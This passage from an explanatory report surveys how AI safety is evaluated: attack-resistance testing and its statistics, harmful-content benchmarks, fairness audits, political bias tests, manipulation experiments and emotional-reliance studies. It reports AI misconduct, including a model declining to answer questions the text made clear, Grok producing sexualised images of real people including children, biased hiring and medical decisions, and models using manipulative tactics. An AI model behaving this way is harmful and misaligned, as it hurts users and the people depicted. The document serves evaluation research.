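Grader errors are a problem in this test too. If a perfect model faced 100 attempts and the grader had a 1% chance of wrongly marking each response as harmful, the model would fail the test 63% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that both the model and the grader have to be reliable when the attacker has many attempts, and that scores vary more as a result. It called the August results "directional rather than definitive".

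Developers also train models on past attacks, so a good score may only mean that the model has learned to recognise those attacks. To check for this, OpenAI kept some of its automated attackers out of Astra's training. One of these attackers wrote half the prompts in the fixed-prompt test. The multi-turn test used only held-out attackers, which differed considerably from those used in training. Astra still did better than earlier models, which is some evidence that it can also resist unfamiliar attacks.

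### How much does a perfect score prove?

A model that passes every test may still fail sometimes. Suppose its true failure rate is *p*. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*. So after zero failures in *n* tests, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

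| Tests with no failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking's perfect score on extremism is therefore only limited evidence of safety. If the set contained 53 prompts, the model could have passed them all and still fail on more than 5% of similar prompts.

The rule applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled. Passing 300,000 easy questions would not show that a model could withstand a jailbreak. The rule also assumes that the grader catches almost every harmful response. If the grader missed half of them, the tester would need about twice as many tests to rule out the same failure rate.

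### An outside benchmark and the problem of language

The tests above use OpenAI's policies, prompts and graders, which makes sense for a company checking its own product but makes the results hard to compare with other companies' results. If one developer allows fictional violence and another forbids it, the same story could pass the first developer's test and fail the second's. OpenAI warns against directly comparing even its own scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and prompts change.

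The industry and academic consortium MLCommons created AILuminate to give different systems the same test. The first full version, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including hate, self-harm, sexual exploitation of children and weapons that can cause mass casualties. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts and kept half of them secret. Several models grade the responses.

AILuminate gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. A system gets the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its responses break the standard. The lower grades depend on how it compares with a set of reference models, so "Good" means roughly as safe as those models, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. Even if a system had no failures on the 12,000 secret prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 4,000, by the statistical rule of three. The prompts are also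 single messages, so the benchmark would miss harm that develops over a conversation.

A shared test also needs a shared standard for what counts as harmful, and people disagree about that. Displaying a swastika is usually a crime in Germany, but the symbol has a long religious history in Hinduism and Buddhism. A grader that flags every swastika would reject a picture of a temple decorated with one, while a grader that ignores the symbol would miss Nazi propaganda. Similarly, members of a group may use a word among themselves that is a serious insult when an outsider uses it.

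A developer can write one policy for the whole world or adapt it to each place. A single policy is easier to test, but it will reflect some cultures' views more than others'. Testing local policies requires separate prompts and graders for each place, ideally supplied by people who live there.

Results in one language may also be a poor guide to results in another. A model can learn to refuse a request in English but fail to recognise the same request in a language that was rare in its safety training. A grader may have the same weakness and miss the failure. The content tables for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 give one score per category and don't separate languages, so a high average could hide poor protection for people who speak less common languages.

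### Tests the law has prevented

Developers can usually test for harmful content by asking the model to produce it. But images of child sexual abuse are themselves illegal, so a tester who asks for one breaks the law if the model produces it. A British minister told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or confirm that a fix had worked.

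Biology testers avoid a similar problem by using harmless proxies, and developers can do this to some extent with images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a product that checks a request before generating anything, checks any image the user uploads, and checks the finished picture before showing it. A tester could disconnect the image generator and send requests to the initial text check to see whether it blocks them. This would avoid the risk of creating an illegal image.

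But that approach can't show what the generator would produce if the first check failed, or whether the final check would detect it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for detecting new abuse images, and their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses. The data needed to test them is illegal to possess. OpenAI now lists a model card for its own abuse-image classifier on its *Deployment safety* page.

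The British government proposed a solution in November 2025. Under the plan in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers could authorise testing of models by AI developers and by charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

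The proposal became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Crime And Policing Act 2026*. The relevant power took effect on June 29, but the government cannot authorise anyone to test until ministers have written regulations and Parliament has approved them in draft. It can then authorise particular testers, set conditions and charge fees. The regulations may also make it a crime to break the conditions. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's guide for police forces, noted after the first provisions took effect that others still needed further regulations.

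This caution has a drawback, because more of this material is being found. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a government factsheet, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from about 13 the year before, judging by the percentage increase it gives. But a broad exemption for testing would also be dangerous, because someone who wanted the images could claim to be testing a model. Authorising particular organisations and monitoring them reduces that risk, although small developers and independent researchers may find it harder to get permission.

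The new power also covers extreme pornography and sexual images of adults made without their consent, which caused a scandal just before the law passed. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced sexualised images of women and some children and posted many of them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

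The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12. X limited image generation to paying users and later announced that it would block Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The block would address the harm more directly, because paying users could still generate harmful images under the first restriction.

The product's design made this failure much worse. Anyone could use a stranger's photograph, and the result could appear in public, where the victim and her friends would see it. A test that scored the model on isolated requests for sexual images would have missed much of this. Testers would have needed to try the whole product with photographs of consenting adults and consider how many people would use it this way.

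British law now gives developers another reason to run such tests. Since June 29, it has been a crime to make or supply a tool for creating intimate images of people without their consent, if a reasonable person would consider that to be the tool's purpose. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent this use. The EU's bans on such imagery, which begin in December, apply to AI systems more generally.

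## How is unfair treatment tested?

To test for unfair treatment, testers have to compare responses, because each one may be sensible by itself. Suppose a man and a woman with the same experience each ask a chatbot what salary to request for the same job. If it suggests $95,000 to him and $88,000 to her, neither reply would fail a test for harmful content.

One such comparison doesn't prove much, because a model can give the same person different figures on different days. Testers need enough comparisons to tell a pattern from random variation.

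### What can be unequal

In the most direct kind of unfairness, a product works less well for some people than for others. A voice assistant might mishear people with a certain accent more often, or a content filter might wrongly block more of one group's posts. Testers can measure this by comparing error rates between groups.

Stereotyping concerns how a model portrays people. If users ask for stories about a surgeon and a nurse, the model might make the surgeon a man almost every time. No single story is objectionable or causes anyone to lose a job, but millions of them could reinforce the idea that surgery is for men.

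Unequal allocation happens when a model influences who gets something valuable, such as a job, a loan or medical care. This is usually the easiest harm to quantify, because the outcome is a decision.

A model can do well on one test of unfair treatment and badly on another. It might write stereotyped stories but rank male and female job applicants equally, so a test of its stories would be weak evidence about its use in hiring.

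### Counterfactual pairs

The basic tool is the counterfactual pair, which is two prompts that are alike except for a sign of group membership. A tester might submit the same résumé twice, once from "Emily" and once from "Greg", and ask whether to interview the applicant. After many pairs, the tester calculates the gap:

gap = average outcome for group A − average outcome for group B

If the model recommends interviews for 50% of the résumés with men's names and 48% of those with women's names, the gap is two percentage points. Because everything else is equal, the tester can attribute a reliable gap to the names.

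But a name like "Greg" may suggest an age and a social class as well as a gender, so testers use many names for each group. They should also run some pairs in which the name stays the same, to see how much the model's answers vary anyway.

Holding everything else equal also hides some kinds of unfairness. Women are more likely than men to have taken time off to care for children, so a model that marked down every résumé with a career break would reject more women in practice. But it would treat Emily and Greg identically whenever their résumés were identical, and the measured gap would be zero. To find this unfairness, a tester would have to vary the career break too, or use a realistic sample of applicants.

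### How many responses does a test need?

Small gaps take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the true rates are 50% and 48%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level. If the two groups' résumés are unrelated, the number needed in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

That is 19,600 responses in total. Detecting a gap of one point would take about four times as many.

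Pairing reduces the number because much of the variation in an unpaired test comes from the résumés. Some applicants are obviously strong and others obviously weak, and the model will usually make the same decision about them whatever their names are. Only pairs with different decisions say anything about the gap. If *d* is the share of such pairs, the number of pairs needed is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − 0.02²) / 0.02²

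If the decisions differ in 10% of pairs (6% favour the man and 4% favour the woman), the tester needs about 1,950 pairs, or 3,900 responses, which is a fifth of the total needed without pairing. If the decisions differ in half the pairs, as they would if the two résumés were unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number of responses needed.

Testing combinations of groups takes still more work. Suppose a model recommends interviews for 52% of white women, 48% of white men, 48% of Black women and 52% of Black men. If the four groups are the same size, the average is 50% for women, men, white applicants and Black applicants alike. A tester who looked at gender and race separately would miss the four-point gaps between some of the combined groups.

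Two genders, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations. At 9,800 unpaired responses per combination, the test would need 294,000 responses. The 30 groups also allow 435 pairwise comparisons, and at the 5% level about 22 of them would look significant even if the model were fair. The simplest correction for these false positives would nearly triple the number of responses needed.

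Generating 300,000 responses with a language model is affordable. Getting enough realistic prompts is harder, because 300,000 responses to the same 50 résumés would show only how the model treats those 50.

### Multiple-choice questions about stereotypes

Google DeepMind has tested Gemini on BBQ, a bias benchmark that Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2021. BBQ has more than 58,000 questions on characteristics such as age, race, religion and disability. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say which of them was not comfortable using the phone.

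In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't identify the person in question, so the right answer is that there is not enough information. A model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds a sentence that identifies the person, who is sometimes the grandson. This version catches models that follow the stereotype despite the evidence, as well as models that always answer that there is not enough information.

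The bias score for disambiguated questions uses only answers that name a person:

bias = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers that name a person) − 1

A score of 0 means that half the answers fit the stereotype and half go against it, and 1 means that every answer fits it. If 60 of 100 answers fit the stereotype, the score is 0.2. For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues multiply this score by the model's error rate, so a model that is wrong only 1% of the time can't score above 0.01, even if all its mistakes fit the stereotype.

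Leading models now answer nearly all the ambiguous questions correctly. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported more than 99% accuracy on ambiguous questions but about 82% on disambiguated ones. The model rarely guessed, but it sometimes declined to name the person even when the text made the answer clear. A near-zero bias score would not reveal this problem, because declining to answer doesn't count as bias.

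Multiple-choice questions also differ from most real use, since people rarely ask a chatbot to guess which of two strangers is bad with phones. A model that has learned to recognise this kind of question may still stereotype people when it writes a story or a reference letter.

### OpenAI's first-person fairness test

OpenAI tried to test fairness in conditions closer to real use in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. "First-person" fairness means fairness to the user, rather than to someone like a job applicant whose résumé the user gives to the model. ChatGPT can remember users' names, so the researchers tested whether a user's name affected the replies.

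In one study, researchers took real requests, generated responses for users with different names, and had another model judge whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. When a user asked an older model for simple projects for "ECE", it suggested early childhood education projects for "Jessica" and electrical and computer engineering projects for "William".

OpenAI found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, although the rate reached about 1% on some kinds of task with older models. The grader agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race.

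OpenAI's recent system cards report a narrower version of this test. A simulated user gives a name more common among men or women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o rates the differences between the responses. OpenAI uses more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini, an older model. It considers these prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the difference in biased answers between men's and women's names.

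| Model | Score on the hard prompts | Reported score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.128 | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.0997 | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.088 | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.112 | 0.0112 |

GPT-5.5's score is 27% worse than GPT-5.4's, but OpenAI says the difference is within the margin of error. This is plausible. The difference is 2.4 points on the hard prompts, and its standard error would be about 1.7 points if each of 600 prompts gave a yes-or-no result. The test is too small to establish whether GPT-5.5 is actually worse.

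Dividing by ten is the weakest step. The prompts were hard for GPT-4o-mini, but they may not be exactly ten times harder than ordinary traffic for GPT-5.5, which may fail on different prompts. OpenAI could check this with ordinary conversations, as it did in 2024 and now does for harassment. Until then, the reported scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often users encounter bias. They also aren't comparable to the 0.1% figure from 2024, which came from different prompts.

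The test covers only gender stereotypes. It could miss a model that avoided stereotypes in its advice to everyone but made more mistakes for one group. It also can't show whether a model would rank applicants fairly.

OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.6 and published the results as a chart, without stating in the text whether they were good enough. The cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 have a section on bias between those on alignment and preparedness. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the section in that position is about monitoring the model's reasoning. The card's overview lists seven important points about the launch's safety, none about unequal treatment. This suggests that fairness had little part in how OpenAI presented the launch, though the company may still have run the test.

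### Audits of hiring

Outside researchers have done much of the work on allocation. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models score about 361,000 fictional résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

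In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that an instruction not to discriminate removed bias in simple hiring prompts but not in more realistic ones. When they added details such as a real company's description of its culture and a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, despite the instruction. The models favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones.

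The two studies' results agree on gender but differ on Black men. Both could be correct, because the studies used different models and tasks, but it would be unwise to conclude that language models in general favour or disfavour any group. The models tested are also older than today's leading ones.

A developer who had tested with only the simple prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have helped either, because the models justified their decisions without mentioning race or gender. Karvonen and Marks found a remedy that still worked when the prompts included realistic details. They edited the models' internal representations of race and gender while the models were running, which usually reduced the gap to under one point.

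### Audits of medical advice

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency-department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions with the same medical facts. One version gave no personal details, and the other 31 described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or wealthy. The models gave more than 1.7 million responses.

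The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as high-income. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments about six or seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They also recommended urgent care or invasive procedures more often for patients labelled as Black or homeless.

In hiring, an interview is always better than a rejection, so the group that is interviewed less often is worse off. In medicine, a gap between groups is harder to interpret, because an extra scan might find a tumour or might only expose the patient to unnecessary radiation. Omar and colleagues needed doctors' judgements as well as the gap, because two groups could receive equally bad care.

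### Dialect

Developers can train a model to ignore fairly obvious signals such as names and labels, but the way people write is a subtler signal. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked the models to judge the writers. In an imaginary criminal trial, the models convicted 68.7% of the writers who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English.

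When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the same models tended to give much more positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved what the models said openly about race without removing the prejudice against the dialect. Testing with only direct questions would have made these models seem much fairer than they were.

Dialect can also affect the quality of a model's replies. Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, had native speakers rate GPT-3.5's replies to several varieties of English. Replies to other varieties, such as Nigerian and Indian English, were 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension than replies to standard American and British English. They also showed 9% worse comprehension.

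Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still useful, but keeping everything else equal is harder with dialect than with names, because translating a text into another dialect may change its tone or meaning. Testers need fluent speakers to check that it hasn't.

### Political even-handedness

Developers use similar methods to test whether a model treats political views evenly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same task written from opposite sides, such as a request for an essay for a policy and a request for one against it. A grader compares the depth and quality of the two responses. The pair fails if, for example, one side gets three careful paragraphs and the other gets a short list of caveats.

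Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.1 as even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The main grader was an Anthropic model, which could have been biased towards other Anthropic models, so the company repeated the grading with GPT-5 and got broadly similar results. The difference between 94% and 97% is too small to support a firm conclusion, given how much the results depend on the choice of topics and instructions.

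OpenAI's test, also from 2025, rates individual responses. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic framed from five political perspectives. An automated grader looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- escalating the user's political language
- expressing the model's own political opinions
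- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3. Fox News' "Capitalism at its best" described the work as part of a wider effort to reassure users.

The two tests could give different results for the same model. If a model refuses to write a persuasive essay for either side, Anthropic's comparison would rate the two responses as equally unhelpful, which is why the company also counts refusals separately. OpenAI's grader might mark both down. A small difference in enthusiasm, however, might be obvious when two essays are side by side but invisible in either one alone.

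The industry has no agreed definition of political bias, as Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* noted. Equal treatment is a reasonable aim when people disagree about values, such as how to weigh liberty against equality, but it is less suitable when they disagree about facts. If asked for one essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they don't, an honest model should not make both equally convincing.

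### What does fairness require?

Most of the tests above are based on equal treatment, the idea that a model is fair if its response doesn't change when only the group changes. The idea is appealing because nobody gains or loses from a characteristic that should be irrelevant, and because a tester can check it without deciding who deserves the job.

Other people care more about equal outcomes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and by the employer's criteria 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A perfectly accurate model that did not use gender would select 60 men and 40 women. It would pass every counterfactual test, but its selection rates for men and women would differ by 20 percentage points. To select 50 of each, the employer would have to reject 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women.

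Whether equal outcomes are unfair to the 10 men depends on what "qualified" means. If the employer's criteria include years of uninterrupted work, and those years do little to predict performance, then the figures of 60 and 40 result from an unfair standard. A test of equal treatment can't reveal this because it uses the employer's criteria as given. A large gap in outcomes is at least a reason to examine those criteria.

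Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that several plausible definitions of fairness are generally incompatible in a system that scores people's risk, so better engineering wouldn't remove the conflict. One definition requires a given score to mean the same probability in each group. Others require people with the same outcome to receive the same average score across groups. A system can satisfy all of these only if it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in every group.

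Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently, and they call a model's ability to do this "difference awareness". *Fairness through Difference Awareness* introduces eight benchmarks with about 16,000 questions. Some questions test facts, such as whether the law allows a certain job to be restricted to one group. Others test value judgements, such as whether a remark is more harmful when it is about one group than another. The benchmarks also include questions where the groups should be treated alike, so a model can't score well by always treating them differently.

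Wang and colleagues tested ten models, and some with nearly perfect scores on older bias benchmarks did much worse on these. Instructions meant to reduce bias could lower scores further. These results fit with Sonnet 4.5's tendency to decline to answer disambiguated BBQ questions. If training rewards a model for ignoring group differences, it may ignore them even when they matter.

Difference awareness is hard to object to when the facts are clear. A model should not give a man advice about his risk of ovarian cancer merely to be consistent. But people often disagree about which differences are real or relevant. For years, American laboratories used a formula that adjusted estimates of kidney function for Black patients. Defenders thought the adjustment made the estimates more accurate, while critics argued that it treated race as biology and could delay Black patients' access to transplants.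 In 2021, a task force of the leading American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race. A benchmark written today might therefore mark a model wrong for including the adjustment, even though one written in 2015 might have required it.

### Why is there no pass mark?

OpenAI could base its virology threshold on the scores of experts SecureBio had tested, because the questions have right answers and experts are better at finding them than other people.

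Human recruiters can't provide the same kind of standard for fairness, because they discriminate too. In a study published in 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to large American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than applicants with distinctively white names. A model with a gap of one point would be fairer than these employers. It might be reasonable to prefer the model, but the people it disadvantaged could still object.

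Requiring a gap of exactly zero does not work either, because no finite test can prove that a gap is zero, and a large enough test will detect differences too small to matter. Someone has to decide how large a gap is tolerable, and the answer depends partly on whether they express it as a difference or a ratio. When a model selects about half of all applicants, a gap of one percentage point between groups changes a person's chances very little. When it selects 2% of one group and 1% of another, the gap is also one point, but members of the second group are half as likely to be selected.

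As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators have long treated it as evidence of a possible problem if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Rates of 50% and 48% pass, with a ratio of 0.96, while rates of 2% and 1% fail, with a ratio of 0.5. But the rule was meant to help decide which employers to investigate, and it doesn't account for how many people are affected. If a model screened a million people, half of them in each group, rates of 50% and 48% would mean 10,000 fewer favourable decisions for the disadvantaged group.

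It is also unclear how to apply such a rule to a fairytale. Developers could still choose a limit for each use, explain it, and commit to acting if a model exceeded it. OpenAI has done this with its thresholds for advanced biology, some of which rest largely on expert opinion because no human score was available. Its fairness scores have no such thresholds, so a reader can see whether GPT-5.5 did better or worse than GPT-5.4, but not what result would have led OpenAI to delay the release.

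## How are harms measured that appear only when people use a system?

Researchers have to study people as well as a model's answers to find out whether those people believe the answers, come to depend on the chatbot, or pass a false claim on to their friends.

### From a false answer to its effects

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues divided safety evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers the system on its own, including its outputs. The human interaction layer covers what happens between the system and the person using it. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and society.

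Suppose a chatbot tells a man with high blood pressure that a herbal supplement can replace his pills. At the capability layer, testers can ask the model thousands of medical questions and count how often it makes such false claims. At the human interaction layer, researchers study whether people believe the claim and act on it. The man might ask his pharmacist or stop taking the pills. At the systemic layer, they study how widely the claim spreads. If he posts it in an online group for patients, other members might repeat it, or a doctor might correct it.

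A model can do better at one layer and worse at the next. If a model makes false claims in 5% of its answers and people believe 20% of them, 1% of its answers mislead someone. If a newer model makes false claims in only 2% of its answers, but people trust it enough to believe 80% of them, the figure rises to 1.6%. The newer model would look safer in a test of the answers alone.

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing evaluations of generative AI in October 2023 and found few that went beyond the capability layer. Researchers have since run several large studies of people using chatbots.

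### Methods for studying people and institutions

| Method | What it can establish | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with participants | Whether a system changes beliefs or behaviour under the conditions of the test | Before or after release |
| Study of usage logs | How often certain kinds of conversation occur among real users | Once people are using the product |
| Field audit | Whether an organisation's real decisions treat people unequally | Once an organisation relies on the system |
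| Incident record | That a kind of harm can happen, and how | After the harm |
| Long-term survey | How users' lives change over months or years | Long after release |

Experiments work like the uplift trials with novices. Researchers can't try to talk someone out of taking real medicine, so they use invented products and small sums of money.

Usage logs cover real behaviour, but they are private, so researchers often have a language model label the conversations and report only totals and summaries. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used this method to look for signs that chatbots could disempower people by weakening their control over their own beliefs and choices. Its first filter missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations. Logs also end when the user closes the chat, so they might show that a chatbot told a man to stop taking his pills, but not whether he stopped.

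A field audit examines decisions that an organisation has made. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues audited a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because the program predicted future costs and the health system had spent less on Black patients. The program did not use race, so testing it on a counterfactual pair, two patient records that differ only in race, would have shown no difference.

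Incident records help uncover harms that nobody thought to test for. Weidinger and colleagues cite an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which several news outlets reported as real and which briefly moved the US stock market. This case shows that a fake image can affect a market, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the fakes that had no effect. Trends are also hard to interpret because AI use changes over time. If reported incidents double while AI use triples, the rate of harm may have fallen by a third.

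Long-term surveys can detect slow changes, but many participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached only 439 again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less interaction with people and, through that, lower well-being. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left. Some users may also have turned to the chatbot because their lives were already getting worse.

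### The Collingridge dilemma

Most of these methods work only after release, which leads to a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. By the time a technology's effects are clear, people depend on it and it is hard to change.

AI companions are one example. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. By then, some adults thought of their chatbot as a partner. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. The share of negative posts in the Replika forum rose from 13% in the 30 days before the update to 38% in the 30 days after. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model with the reportedly colder GPT-5 in August 2025, the share in the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%.

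People who post on these forums are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, and a sad post isn't enough to diagnose someone. But the study suggests that some people were so attached that a change to the product hurt them. A developer that had discovered this with a few hundred test users could have changed the design with much less harm.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

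Google DeepMind and the EU list manipulation as a severe risk, but developers test for it with social science methods, such as questionnaires and control groups.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people evidence and lets them weigh it, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. The Google DeepMind researchers separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their minds.

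They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an initial opinion about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and the researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

- The control group read cards that favoured one side.
- The second group talked to a model with a hidden goal of changing their opinion. The researchers told the model not to deceive them.
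- The third group talked to a model that the researchers had told to use specific manipulative tactics.

Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

In the policy studies, the model used at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its responses when told to do so and in 8.8% when not. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. For opinions about investments and supplements, however, the instruction to manipulate did increase some effects.

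The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested the model only on British people's views on policy could therefore misjudge the risk to Indian investors.

These experiments don't establish how much of the change came from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have responded to ordinary arguments. The experiments also avoided causing real harm, so their results are indirect evidence about the harm that matters most.

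### Can AI out-persuade experts?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI and skilled people persuade others. The preprint, first released in June 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

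| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They still lost to the AI, even after coaching that let them practise against it and see what it would have written in their place.

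The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were very bad at noticing inaccurate claims.

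Google DeepMind's definition of manipulation excludes changing people's minds with accurate facts. But a model that does this could also overwhelm people with false claims about as effectively, so the experiment is evidence of an ability that someone could use to manipulate people.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence that professional canvassers raised it by.

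Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to transform someone's politics. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

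It is hard to tell from these measurements of opinion change whether a model has reached Google DeepMind's critical level, which requires additional harm at a severe scale. An evaluator would also have to estimate how many people an attacker could reach, whether they would keep talking to the model without being paid, and what they would do with their new opinions. Even if opinion change were measured precisely, most of that estimate would depend on judgement. Google DeepMind included earlier results from its experiments in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro.

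### Emotional reliance

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

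People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers accounted for where each person started on these measures, but they did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT. For example, someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

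On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. Dropout is another problem, since only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited finished.

For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. However, those with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those with text. If an engaging voice harms people by making them use the product more, a comparison that holds usage constant will miss that harm, so a developer deciding whether to release the voice needs to know its total effect.

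The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), applied automated labels to more than 3 million real conversations. Most of about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode almost never had conversations with signs of emotional involvement, but for a few people these were more than half of all their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether ChatGPT or something else in these people's lives had caused the pattern.

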